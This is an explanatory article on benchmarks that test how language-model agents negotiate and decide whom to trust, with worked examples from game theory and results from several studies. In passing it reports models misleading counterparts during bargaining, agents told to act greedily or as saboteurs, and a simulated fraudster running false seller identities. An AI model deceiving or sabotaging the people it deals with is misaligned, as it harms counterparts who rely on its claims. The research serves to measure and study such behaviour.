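# Benchmarks for negotiation and selective trust among language model agents

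## What these benchmarks test

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare computer systems. Most benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consist of questions with known answers, but negotiation benchmarks have models play games with each other. Two or more models haggle over a price, settle the terms of a contract or vote on a joint project, and each has to decide how much to believe the others. Similar exchanges already take place in business. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) gives the example of health insurance, where hospitals have begun to use language models to write claims and insurers use AI agents to screen them.

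### One used car

An experimenter might instruct a language model to play the seller of a used car and allow it only to send a message, name a price, accept or walk away. A model set up like this is called an agent. The party it deals with is its counterpart, which may be another model, a person or a simple program. The seller knows whether the gearbox is sound but the buyer does not, and neither knows the other's price limit. Facts like these, which only one side knows, are called private information.

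That limit is called the reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal. Suppose the gearbox is sound, a dealer would pay the seller $4,600, and the car is worth $5,100 to the buyer. Any price between those two figures leaves both parties better off. The $500 difference is the surplus, the total gain from making a deal, and haggling decides how the two split it. At a price of $5,000, the seller gains $400 and the buyer gains $100.

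Now suppose the gearbox is failing. The car is worth $4,700 to the buyer, and the dealer would pay only $4,400 because he would find the fault. A sale to the buyer still creates a surplus of $300, but at a price of $5,000 the seller gains $600 and the buyer loses $300. Before paying, the buyer cannot tell whether the gearbox is failing.

So the buyer has to rely on what the seller tells it. A message like "Somebody else is coming to look at four o'clock" is cheap talk: it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and can't be checked by the buyer. Economists have an old theory of when cheap talk can carry information, and a separate one for claims that come with evidence. "The gearbox is sound" is a verifiable claim, because the buyer can pay a mechanic to test it. The used-car listings in the game of Mahmud and colleagues mix the two kinds, and the buyer can check only a few items. In *Strategic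 Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), the seller privately chooses both the quality of its goods and the quality it advertises, and may attach a warranty. The buyer learns the true quality only after purchase, so it can use that knowledge only in later sales.

The economist George Akerlof made the used-car problem famous in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer an average price, which is too low for owners of good cars, so those owners withdraw and the remaining cars are worse. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates such a market with language models as the twelve buyers and twelve sellers. Some of the sellers are false identities of one fraudster. Buyers made roughly ten bids a round when there were three false sellers and about six when there were nine. Some of that fall was sensible, since only three honest sellers were left to buy from.

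### Why a list of questions is not enough

A negotiation has no answer key, because whether a move is good depends on how the other party responds. An opening offer of $4,700 for a car is good against a seller that gives way under pressure but bad against one that takes offence and leaves. In *PieArena*, a benchmark that grew out of business-school negotiation exercises, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage of the method. Because both parties determine the outcome, a model has no fixed set of answers to memorise.

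In place of the key, the experimenter needs a counterpart and a payoff rule. The payoff rule is a formula that turns every way the game can end, including with no deal, into a number for each side. For the buyers in *Agent Bazaar* it is

payoff = q × $50,000 − price,

where q is the car's true quality on a scale from 0.1 to 1. A car in poor condition has a q of 0.1 and is worth $5,000, whatever the advertisement claimed for it. The experimenter also deals out the private information, and so knows afterwards which of the seller's claims were true. Nobody watching a real sale has that advantage, and without it there would be no way to score honesty or trust.

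A model's results depend on its counterpart. In each episode, which is one complete play of a game from first message to deal or breakdown, a model may face a copy of itself (self-play), a different model (cross-play), or a scripted counterpart whose behaviour the experimenter fixes in advance. A script gives every model the same opposition, but it measures skill only against that script. Cross-play is closer to a real market, but its rankings depend on which models are included. In the larger of the two settings that Mahmud and colleagues used, no pairing of sender and receiver was stable. One side could always do better by switching to another model, and these switches formed a cycle, so no model was best regardless of its counterpart.

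### When to believe a claim

An agent trusts well in such a game if it trusts selectively, believing reliable claims and partners and doubting unreliable ones. Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true. The philosopher Onora O'Neill takes a similar view of trust in public life. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls more trust "a stupid aim" and says she wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy.

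A short decision rule makes this exact. Accepting a claim gains the buyer G if the claim is true and loses it L if the claim is false. Refusing gives 0. Let p be the chance that the claim is true. On average, accepting brings in pG − (1 − p)L, so the buyer should accept when

pG > (1 − p)L.

The sociologist James Coleman gave an earlier version of this rule in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay in a Berlin yearbook for 1981/82. He treats placing trust as a bet that is worth making when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G, which is the same inequality rearranged. In one of his cases, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned a London merchant bank to ask for £200,000, and the bank committed the money within minutes.

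Coleman's rule has only two options, to trust or not to trust. The economist Harvey James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objected that people who withhold trust seldom simply refuse the deal; they can also pay to check. Suppose the buyer can pay a fee c to find out for certain whether the claim is true. It will accept if the claim is true and refuse if it is false, for an average payoff of pG − c. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what the buyer would have done otherwise.

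If the buyer would have accepted without checking, the check prevents the loss when the claim is false, which saves (1 − p)L on average. If the buyer would have refused, the check lets it accept good deals it would have missed, which adds pG on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if c is less than both pG and (1 − p)L.

The car at $5,000 gives G = 100 and L = 300, and the buyer should accept unchecked only if p is above 0.75.

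| Chance that the claim is true (p) | Average result of accepting unchecked | Best choice without a check | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −260 | refuse | 10 |
| 0.50 | −100 | refuse | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0 | either | 75 |
| 0.80 | 20 | accept | 60 |
| 0.99 | 96 | accept | 3 |

At p = 0.8 the mechanic's check is worth up to $60, because one car in five would have cost the buyer $300. At p = 0.99 it is worth up to $3. At p = 0.5 it is worth up to $50, because without it the buyer would refuse and lose the chance at a sound car. A check is worth most at p = 0.75, where the buyer cannot decide, which fits Coleman's remark that people look for information to move their estimate away from the critical point. An agent wastes money if it always checks or never checks.

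The rule also gives a way to measure mistakes by regret, which is the payoff of a stated better policy minus the payoff the agent got. If the mechanic charges $30 and p is 0.8, checking earns $50 on average and accepting without checking earns $20, so a buyer that skips the mechanic has an average regret of $30.

Real benchmarks can require more confidence from a buyer than this example does. In *Agent Bazaar*, the cheapest car in the top "mint" category costs $42,500. The buyer gains $7,500 if the car is as advertised and loses $37,500 if it is a wreck. If those are the only two possibilities, the buyer should be more than 83% sure that the car is as advertised before it bids. A buyer that passes on most listings may therefore be acting correctly, even if it looks timid in the logs.

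The rule simplifies in two important ways. It assumes a perfect check, although many real checks miss things. It also takes p as given, although between two strategic agents p depends partly on the buyer's own habits. In James's model, an employee who knows that the employer is monitoring him is more likely to do the work as agreed. Similarly, a seller that expects a mechanic to inspect the car has less reason to lie about the gearbox. Estimating p is also harder than applying the rule, and an agent has to base its estimate on the price, the wording of the message or, in repeated games, the partner's record.

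### Why the average level of trust is a poor score

It would be easy to count how often an agent believes what it hears and call the result its trust. The number is nearly useless. Consider one agent that believes 90% of the true claims it meets and 80% of the false ones, and another that believes 70% of the true claims and 20% of the false. The first is far more trusting. It is also close to blind, since it treats truth and falsehood almost alike. A better score subtracts one rate from the other:

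discrimination = share of true claims believed − share of false claims believed.

The first agent scores 0.10 and the second 0.50. An agent that believes everything, believes nothing, or decides by tossing a coin scores 0. The first agent is highly credulous, meaning it tends to accept claims whether or not they are true.

With the stakes of the car sale and half of all claims true, the first agent loses an average of $75 per claim and the second gains $5, while an agent that rejects every claim earns nothing. When 90% of claims are true, both agents earn $57 per claim, slightly less than the $60 earned by an agent that believes everything. If a benchmark reports only money, its ranking of the two agents therefore depends on the proportion of claims that are true. The discrimination score is useful because it does not depend directly on that proportion.

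Psychologists who study false news also distinguish between the ability to tell true from false and a general leaning towards belief or doubt. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* finds that both predict how readily people judge misinformation to be true. The distinction matters when trying to repair a credulous agent. An instruction to be suspicious may lower the rates at which the agent believes lies and true statements. If both rates fall by the same amount, the agent has become more suspicious but no better at telling lies from truth.

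*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* uses the usual measure in that field, which converts each of the two rates into standard deviations on a normal curve before subtracting. The two agents score about 0.44 and 1.37 on this scale, in the same order as before. Unlike the simple difference, this measure gives more weight to changes near the extremes, so moving a rate from 89% to 99% affects the score much more than moving it from 45% to 55%. Mahmud and colleagues instead count all the claims a receiver disbelieves ("skepticism") and, separately, the true claims among them ("paranoia").

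### Three abilities in one payoff

Getting a good deal, being honest and knowing whom to believe are separate abilities, but the games test them together, so a payoff alone does not show which ones an agent has. If a buyer pays $5,000 for a car with a failing gearbox and ends up $300 down, it may have believed a false claim. Or it may have thought there was a 50% chance the gearbox was failing, which would make the car worth $4,900 to it on average, and then failed to negotiate the price down that far. The seller's $600 gain could likewise come from good bargaining or from lying about the gearbox.

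In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained over groceries in self-play. Their average payoffs were within 0.01 of one another, as a fraction of the surplus, while their honesty ratings ranged from 1.11 to about 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 4. These results don't show that equally skilled bargainers can differ in honesty, because similar payoffs in self-play don't imply equal skill. The buyer's and seller's shares add up to the whole surplus whenever they make a deal, so the average over both roles is half the deal rate, and all five models almost always made a deal.

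Another result from the same experiments is stronger evidence. In all five models, when only one side knew the other's reservation price, the informed side was regularly misleading but still got the smaller share of the surplus, so dishonesty did not go together with a good deal.

A model can also rank high at persuading others and low at judging their claims, or the reverse. In the tournaments of Mahmud and colleagues, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked second of five as a sender of claims and fourth as a receiver, while Gemini-3-Flash ranked first as a receiver and fourth as a sender. Mahmud and colleagues call the two competences "largely inverse". Five models are weak evidence for that, and one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, came last in both roles, but a single ranking of the five would still be misleading.

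Agents that can tell whom to trust may not negotiate much better as a result. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in repeated five-party negotiations in which one party secretly wants the talks to fail. The other agents usually identified the saboteur within a few games. But with only their own trust scores to guide them, they did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without scores. Clear gains, of up to 23 percentage points, came only after the experimenters added instructions on how to use the scores.

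## How a negotiation game is built and scored

The experimenter decides who may veto a deal, what each side knows and what walking away is worth. These choices determine what a payoff can show about an agent, and they can change which model scores best.

### The parts of a game

The experimenter first assigns roles. A price game needs only a buyer and a seller. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a building project such as an airport. One party wants to build it and another holds the budget. The others, including environmentalists, want a share of the benefits, restrictions on the project, or no project. The builder makes the first and last proposals, and either it or the budget holder can veto a deal. Because these roles are unequal, a fair comparison has to let every model play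 every role.

The issues are the points the parties must settle, such as price, location or start date. The airport game has five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. If price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. With more issues, the parties can trade concessions, because they seldom care equally about all of them.

A payoff table gives each party a number of points for every option. A party's score for a deal is the sum of its points for the options in that deal, up to 100 in the airport game. Each party also has a threshold, the lowest score it should accept, which serves as its reservation price.

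Each agent sees a shared description of the project and its own payoff table, but not the other agents' tables, so it has to infer the others' preferences from the conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues told the agents not to reveal their scores and gave each one a private scratchpad for calculations.

Turn order also matters. In the airport game, the six agents speak four times each, in random order, and each sees only the last six messages. In *PieArena*, the benchmark adapted from business-school exercises, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the side that opened a price negotiation got only about 46% of the surplus against an equally skilled opponent, leaving aside any advantage of its role.

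In most of these games, messages are not binding and only a formal act counts. An agent in the airport game may support a deal for many turns without committing to it. After the last turn, the builder names a final deal without a vote, and a program checks whether it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the builder and the budget holder. In *PieArena*, which is closer to ordinary practice, each side must record the terms at the end, and the deal stands only if the two records agree.

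A game ends when someone accepts an offer, someone walks away or the turns run out. The payoff for ending without a deal affects how the parties negotiate. In one variant of the airport game, Abdelnabi and colleagues turned a party into a saboteur by giving it more points for no deal than the 100 it could get from the best deal.

In some games, the correct outcome is no deal. In one *PieArena* case, the buyer of a site insists on using it freely and the seller insists on preserving its present use, so no price can satisfy both. Zhu and colleagues used this case to screen models and kept only those that walked away in every run.

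### A job offer with two issues

Suppose a recruiter and a candidate have to settle a salary and a place of work. Each sees only its own column of points.

| Issue | Option | Candidate's points | Recruiter's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $60,000 | 0 | 70 |
| Salary | $65,000 | 15 | 40 |
| Salary | $70,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Place of work | office | 0 | 30 |
| Place of work | half office, half home | 40 | 20 |
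| Place of work | home | 70 | 10 |

Each side scores 40 points for walking away, since the candidate has another offer and the recruiter has another applicant. Only three of the nine possible deals give both sides more than 40 points.

The candidate cares mostly about working at home and the recruiter mostly about salary, so both do better by trading one issue for the other than by compromising on each. The middle option on both issues gives the candidate 55 points and the recruiter 60, which are gains of 15 and 20 over walking away. If the candidate instead accepts $60,000 in return for working at home, the gains double to 30 and 40.

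Now let an agent play the candidate in four episodes.

| Result | Candidate's gain | Recruiter's gain | Candidate's share of the surplus | Surplus as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000, home | 30 | 40 | 43% | 100% |
| $65,000, half and half | 15 | 20 | 43% | 50% |
| $65,000, home | 45 | 10 | 82% | 79% |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | none to divide | 0% |

The agent's deal rate is 75%, and its average share of the surplus in the three deals is 56%. Over all four episodes the two sides created 40 points of surplus on average, 30 short of the 70 that the best joint deal offers. Zhu and colleagues compute the same quantities for *PieArena*:

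share = own gain ÷ (own gain + counterpart's gain)

efficiency = joint gain ÷ largest possible joint gain

None of these scores is enough alone. Deal rate counts all three deals equally. The agent's share is 43% both in the compromise and in the deal that earned it twice as much. The agent's best deal gained it 45 points, but the two sides' combined gain was 15 points below the maximum. Whether that counts as good negotiating depends on whom the agent is working for.

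When price is the only issue, every deal between the two reservation prices creates the same surplus, so the score can omit efficiency. Multiplying the deal rate by the agent's average share of the surplus when a deal is reached gives its average share over all episodes, with failures counted as zero. Here that is 0.75 × 0.56, or 42%.

### The scorable games and their reproduction

In 2023 and 2024, one benchmark had two agents negotiate a rental agreement with structured terms, and another, NegotiationArena, had four models bargain with one another. The airport game had more parties and more possible deals than a price game can offer. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who created it, called their games "scorable" and intended others to build on it. They wrote three more games with the help of a language model and adjusted the scores so that each had about 55 acceptable deals out of 720.

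Copies of one model played all six parties, and the game was repeated 20 times. GPT-4 reached an acceptable deal in 81% of its games and GPT-3.5 in 20%, while a deal picked at random would be acceptable about 8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 81% with the best of six sets of instructions on how to reason before speaking, and between 15% and 60% with the other five.

In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with 14 models, most of them small or compressed. They tested whether the games can compare models objectively, whether they are diverse and easy to adjust, and whether agents become greedy or obstructive when told to.

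The comparison of models failed the test. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an acceptable deal. The GPT-4 figures are from the original study, and the last column gives the results of a simple baseline program that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote.

| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport (base game) | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
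| Game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

Mistral-Small scores 25 points higher than GPT-4o mini in the base game but 55 points lower in game 3. Each cell covers 20 games, so chance can explain many of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 16 successes to none. The order of difficulty also varies by model, since game 3 is one of GPT-4's two best games and Mistral-Small's worst. Abdelnabi and colleagues had suspected that the number of zeros in the payoff tables made some games harder. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues counted the zeros and measured how far the parties' preferences overlap, but they found only modest differences between games and attributed the pattern to "unseen factors".

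They also tried 16 versions of the reasoning instructions on two models. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen's from 80% to 95%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues warn that a different prompt could reverse a ranking, but Qwen led under all 16 prompts, by 20 to 85 points, so the evidence for reversals comes from changing the game.

The simple program beats GPT-4o mini in all four games without any conversation. Each party in turn changes the current deal in its own favor, one issue at a time in random order, until the deal meets that party's threshold. On the stricter measure of deals acceptable to all six parties, the program reached 70% in game 1, compared with 10% for GPT-4. An agent can therefore reach a high deal rate in these games without any skill in persuasion, and may get a low one because its arithmetic is poor.

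Faults in the code also affected some of the original scores. When a model forgot the tag that marks its public answer, the program showed its private notes to the other players, and the evaluation recorded a leak of confidential scores. When the builder made no valid final proposal, the program used the builder's last valid one, which inflated the success rate. Correcting these faults matters most for weak models because they break the format more often.

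The claim that the games' difficulty is easy to adjust held up better than the claim that the games are diverse. Lower thresholds and fewer players made agreement more likely, as the original study had found. But all five published games concern construction projects, and so did all ten new ones that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated with the original prompt. After they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, they got games about a military budget and the planning of a conference.

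The agents behaved greedily when instructed to. Qwen's success rate fell from 85% to 15% when all six parties were greedy. GPT-4o mini's rose from 55% to 80% when only the environmental group was greedy. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that this rise occurred because the other parties made concessions earlier, though the difference is only five games out of 20.

Two compressed DeepSeek models reached acceptable deals in 90% and 95% of base games, so deal rate does little to distinguish the best models.

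### TERMS-Bench: a counterpart with known rules

If two language models fail to agree, it is hard to tell which was at fault. One may have been stubborn, or the other may have misread a reasonable offer, and neither model's true preferences are known. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the uncertainty about the counterpart by replacing it with a program. The agent, as buyer or seller, haggles with the program over a single price.

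Before each episode, the program draws a hidden type for the counterpart: a reservation price, an urgency from 0 to 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed rules then determine how a counterpart of that type behaves. It never accepts an offer worse than its reservation price. It is more likely to accept any other offer when the terms are better, its urgency is higher or the deadline is closer. It may walk away only after a few rounds, and only from an offer worse than its reservation price.

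If it makes a counter-offer, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + noise

λ is larger for an urgent or conciliatory counterpart and smaller for an aggressive one. If λ is 0.25, a seller whose limit is $80 and whose last price was $120 would next lower its price by a quarter of the $40 gap, to $110, plus or minus the noise. The rules don't allow it to raise its price.

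The program sets the price first, and then a language model, GPT-5.2, puts the offer into words. The wording may reveal the counterpart's stance or reveal little about it, but it never changes the price. Zhang and colleagues built six families of counterparts. Four combine informative or muted messages with strong or weak reactions to the agent's behaviour, and the other two add noisy prices or hardball tactics. The agent sees the prices and messages, and in every round it states its belief about the counterpart's hidden type. The experimenter can check that belief against the true type.

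Because the rules are known, dynamic programming can be used to calculate how a near-perfect player would do. It starts from the last round, finds the best action in each possible situation and works backwards. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting policy the oracle. The optimality gap is the oracle's average payoff minus the agent's, which makes it a regret in the sense used earlier. It measures distance from the best play against this particular program, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the oracle would be the best negotiator against people.

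To find the cause of a gap, they replay the same episodes and give the agent more information. In one version it receives the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type, given everything so far, and in another it receives the type itself. The gap then splits into three parts:

- inference, the gain from replacing the agent's own guesses with the correct probabilities
- uncertainty, the further gain from knowing the type outright
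- control, the shortfall from the oracle that remains even then

An agent with a large control gap plays badly even when it knows whom it is dealing with.

Thirteen models played 1,800 episodes each. In a third of the episodes, no price could satisfy both sides. Only Qwen3.6-Plus ever made a deal in these episodes, and it did so in 0.17% of them. In the remaining episodes, 12 of the 13 models made a deal more than 95% of the time. Their shares of the surplus varied much more than their deal rates.

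| Agent | Deal rate when a deal was possible | Average share of the surplus, failures included | Share of the oracle's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 66% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 22% |
| Program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 39% | 43% |

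Scoring by deal rate alone would have ranked Doubao first, because it closed the most deals of any model, but it got less from them than nearly all the others. GPT-4o-mini did worse than even the least flexible of the three simple programs, which concedes 1% at a time and earned 27% of the surplus.

For GPT-4o-mini, control accounts for 98% of the gap. Revealing the counterpart's type hardly helps the model because it cannot use the information. The results for stronger models are harder to interpret. For Claude Opus 4.7, inference accounts for 1% of the gap and uncertainty for 130%, which leaves about −31% for control. The negative figure means that the model outscored the oracle once it knew the type. This can happen because the oracle is an approximation, calculated in discrete steps, so its "optimal" policy is not a strict upper limit.

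The small inference component doesn't show that the models guess well. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' beliefs about the counterpart generally failed to improve over ten rounds, and sometimes got worse. The component may be small because better information had little effect on what the models did. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but got only a middling share of the surplus. Sarker and colleagues saw a similar gap between what models knew and how they acted in five-party talks.

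All 13 models also got a smaller share when the counterpart's messages were informative than when they were muted, although more evidence should have helped them or at worst made no difference. The loss ranged from about 1 percentage point for GPT-5.4 to 6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was clearly different from zero for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure unsettled them. If so, the agents judged poorly even though nobody lied to them, because they reacted to the tone of a message and neglected what it revealed about the counterpart.

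The ranking changed little when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial price ranges with price histories for 831 Amazon products and ran 11 of the models again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, with Claude Opus 4.6 first in both, although the loss from informative messages was smaller with the Amazon prices. The counterpart followed the same rules in both versions, so the second run supports the results for other prices but provides little evidence about other opponents.

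Some of the agents bought goods for resale in 192 scenarios, so that the differences between them could be measured in dollars. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and missed 29% of the available profit. The best simple program earned $48,776 and missed half, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%.

### PieArena: live opponents and business students

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, let the models play each other. They screened 326 chat models down to 13. The ranking is based on three business cases. One is a job offer with several issues to negotiate, like the example above but larger, and another is a homeowner haggling with a contractor over a price.

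The third concerns an invention that needs regulatory approval. The inventor is confident of getting it and the firm that wants the licence is not, so a bonus payable only on approval suits them both. If the inventor puts the chance at 60% and the firm at 10%, a promise of $100,000 is worth $60,000 to the inventor and costs the firm $10,000, each by its own estimate. Together, the two sides value the deal $50,000 more than they would if their forecasts matched. A good negotiator notices the disagreement and proposes such a bonus instead of arguing about who is right.

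In each case every model met every other model six times in each role. Zhu and colleagues then fitted a rating to the shares of surplus:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

Here d is the difference between the two models' skill ratings, corrected for role and for who spoke first. Equal ratings give a share of 50%. Using shares keeps more information than counting wins and losses, which would treat a 51% share and a 95% share alike. On episodes held back from the fitting, this method predicted shares better than the Elo system known from chess.

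Over the three cases, GPT-5 had the highest rating (0.22) and ERNIE-4.5 the lowest (−0.36). Ignoring role and order, the formula gives GPT-5 an expected share of 64% against ERNIE-4.5 and 52% against Grok-4.1-Fast, which ranked second.

As in the scorable games, the models' ranking depends on the case. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of 13 when there were several issues to trade and eleventh when price was the only issue, while GPT-5 ranked fourth and first, respectively. Pooling the cases puts Claude Opus 4.5 eighth, which doesn't reflect its performance in either setting. Adding instructions for tracking the counterpart's preferences and planning each round raised ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth to seventh on the cases with several issues. How clearly the ratings can be separated statistically depends on the number of games.

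*PieArena* also roughly measures the impression a negotiator leaves. A language model reads the transcript, without knowing which model it is judging, and scores the negotiator's reputation. In the cases with several issues, negotiators with a better reputation than their counterpart took a smaller share, by about 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in reputation. Being pleasant may reduce a negotiator's share, but the judge may equally think well of a negotiator because it gave a lot away.

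Students in negotiation courses at an American business school provided 167 sessions for comparison. In one job-offer case, 23 pairs of students reached deals worth an average of 87% of the largest possible surplus. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80%.

Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5 to sell it a small property. The model took 60% of the surplus and the students 40%. The difference is statistically significant, but the students always played the seller. In the contractor case, where models had played both sides, Zhu and colleagues estimated that one role gets about 62% of the surplus between equally skilled negotiators. A similar advantage for the buyer in the property case could account for GPT-5's entire lead.

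The other comparison, a second job-offer case in which the two sides swapped roles, avoids this problem. The students took 54% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46%, a difference that chance could explain. The students had just been coached for this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the added planning routine. The result suggests that the model was competitive with trained students, a weaker conclusion than the property sale seemed to support.

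### A model or a script as counterpart

A scripted opponent is most useful for finding out why an agent did badly. Every agent in *TERMS-Bench* faced the same hidden limits and the same random draws, so a difference in results comes from the agents. A *PieArena* rating shows only where a model stands among the other 12, so a developer who learns that a model rates 0.2 above Gemini-2.5-Flash still doesn't know how much more money it could have made.

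Scripting the counterpart gives control, but it has drawbacks. The *TERMS-Bench* counterpart responds to the agent's offers and to how quickly the agent concedes. As Zhang and colleagues describe the rules, even a good argument would not move it. A real supplier might be persuaded by a good argument, take offence or invent a rival bid. A developer could also train a model to beat a script with a published formula without improving how the model negotiates with anyone else.

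Live opponents do all of those things, and they get harder to beat as models improve. Zhu and colleagues emphasize this because models eventually saturate a test of fixed difficulty, as they already have with deal rate. But two models may share the same weakness. If both settle too quickly for the middle option, as in the job-offer compromise above, each will get a respectable share of a surplus half the size it could be. A benchmark with live opponents therefore needs a measure such as efficiency, which compares the deal with the best one available rather than with the other model's result.

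Simple programs are useful even where the main opponents are models, because they show how much skill a score requires, which a ranking of the models alone would not. The programs lost to most of the models in *TERMS-Bench* but won surprisingly often in the scorable games. Seven inexpensive language models and three hand-written programs also played a longer game 242 times, with auctions, hidden offers and bluffing over 50 to 60 turns. Two of the programs did better than most of the models, which overbid, bid against themselves and started trades they didn't have the money to complete. A high rank was more closely associated with careful spending than with heavy spending.

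*TERMS-Bench* and *PieArena* each tested 13 models, but no model appears in both, so their results cannot show whether success against a script predicts success against live opponents.

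## Claims that cannot be checked

A buyer who cannot check a claim can still consider what the seller would gain by lying. A seller who profits from being believed, whether or not the claim is true, has no reason to be accurate, while one who would also lose by making a false claim has a good reason to be. Most dealings fall between these two cases. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can carry in such dealings.

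### Crawford and Sobel's model

A mechanic knows how much work a car needs, and every amount from $0 to $1,000 is equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly what the car needs, but the mechanic wants her to spend $50 more. He sends her a message that costs him nothing and that she cannot check, and she then decides how much to spend. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount that side wanted.

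The owner cannot rely on an exact figure from the mechanic. If she believed it, he would add $50. If she expected that and subtracted $50, he would add $100, and so on.

Vaguer messages can work, because the mechanic can then exaggerate only in large steps. Suppose he can only call the job small, medium or large, and the owner spends the midpoint of the range that word covers. If a small job needs $100, he wants her to spend $150. If he calls it small, she spends $67, which is $83 less than he wants. If he calls it medium, she spends $300, which is $150 more than he wants, so he tells the truth.

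The ranges have to be the right size for this to hold everywhere. Let t be the border between two neighbouring ranges, with lengths ℓ₁ below it and ℓ₂ above it, and let b be the mechanic's bias, the extra amount he wants spent. The owner spends t − ℓ₁/2 after the lower message and t + ℓ₂/2 after the upper one. A mechanic whose true figure is exactly t must find the two equally good, so the amount he wants, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

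t + b = t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4, and therefore ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, b. In thousands of dollars, b is 0.05, so each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges that cover 0 to 1 must have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533.

| Message | Amounts it covers | What the owner spends |
|---|---|---|
| small | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
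| large | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A fourth range does not fit. Even if the shortest range had zero length, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1. In general, N messages can keep distinct meanings only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At a bias of 0.25, or $250, not even two messages can. The mechanic would then call every job large, and the owner would learn nothing from him.

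If the owner ignored the mechanic and always spent $500, her average loss would be 0.083. The three messages still reduce it to 0.016, about 81% less. Both would do even better if she knew the exact figure, and the mechanic's average loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025. But he cannot credibly tell her the figure, because she knows he would add to it.

Three messages are the most that a stable outcome can support, but less informative outcomes are also stable. If the owner ignores everything the mechanic says, the mechanic has no reason to choose his words carefully, so the owner is right to ignore them. The model therefore sets an upper limit on how much strategic parties can tell each other. It also assumes that the owner knows how large the mechanic's bias is.

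### Language models as advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turns this version of the model into a benchmark. A language model takes the mechanic's part. It receives a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sends one message. Each condition uses the same 200 numbers. The instructions have three main wordings. One is neutral, one tells the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stresses honesty.

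The receiver is a statistical program trained on some of a model's messages paired with the true numbers. It then estimates the number behind each of the other messages. To compute the score, the range of possible numbers, from 0 to 1, is divided into 20 equal bins. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the true number's bin that the message removes. A score of 1 means that the receiver can always find the right bin, and 0 means that the messages are useless. The formula above gives the exact ranges, so it also determines the highest score that strategic parties could reach at each bias.

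Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The averages below exclude Llama, which broke the message format in 16% of its replies.

| Bias | Most messages that can survive | Highest score in theory | Average score of the models |
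|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models told the receiver 1.8 times as much as the theory allows at the smallest bias and 4.5 times as much at the largest. Their messages became less informative as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. Telling them to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite studies which found that people also tend to say more than the theory predicts in laboratory versions of the game.

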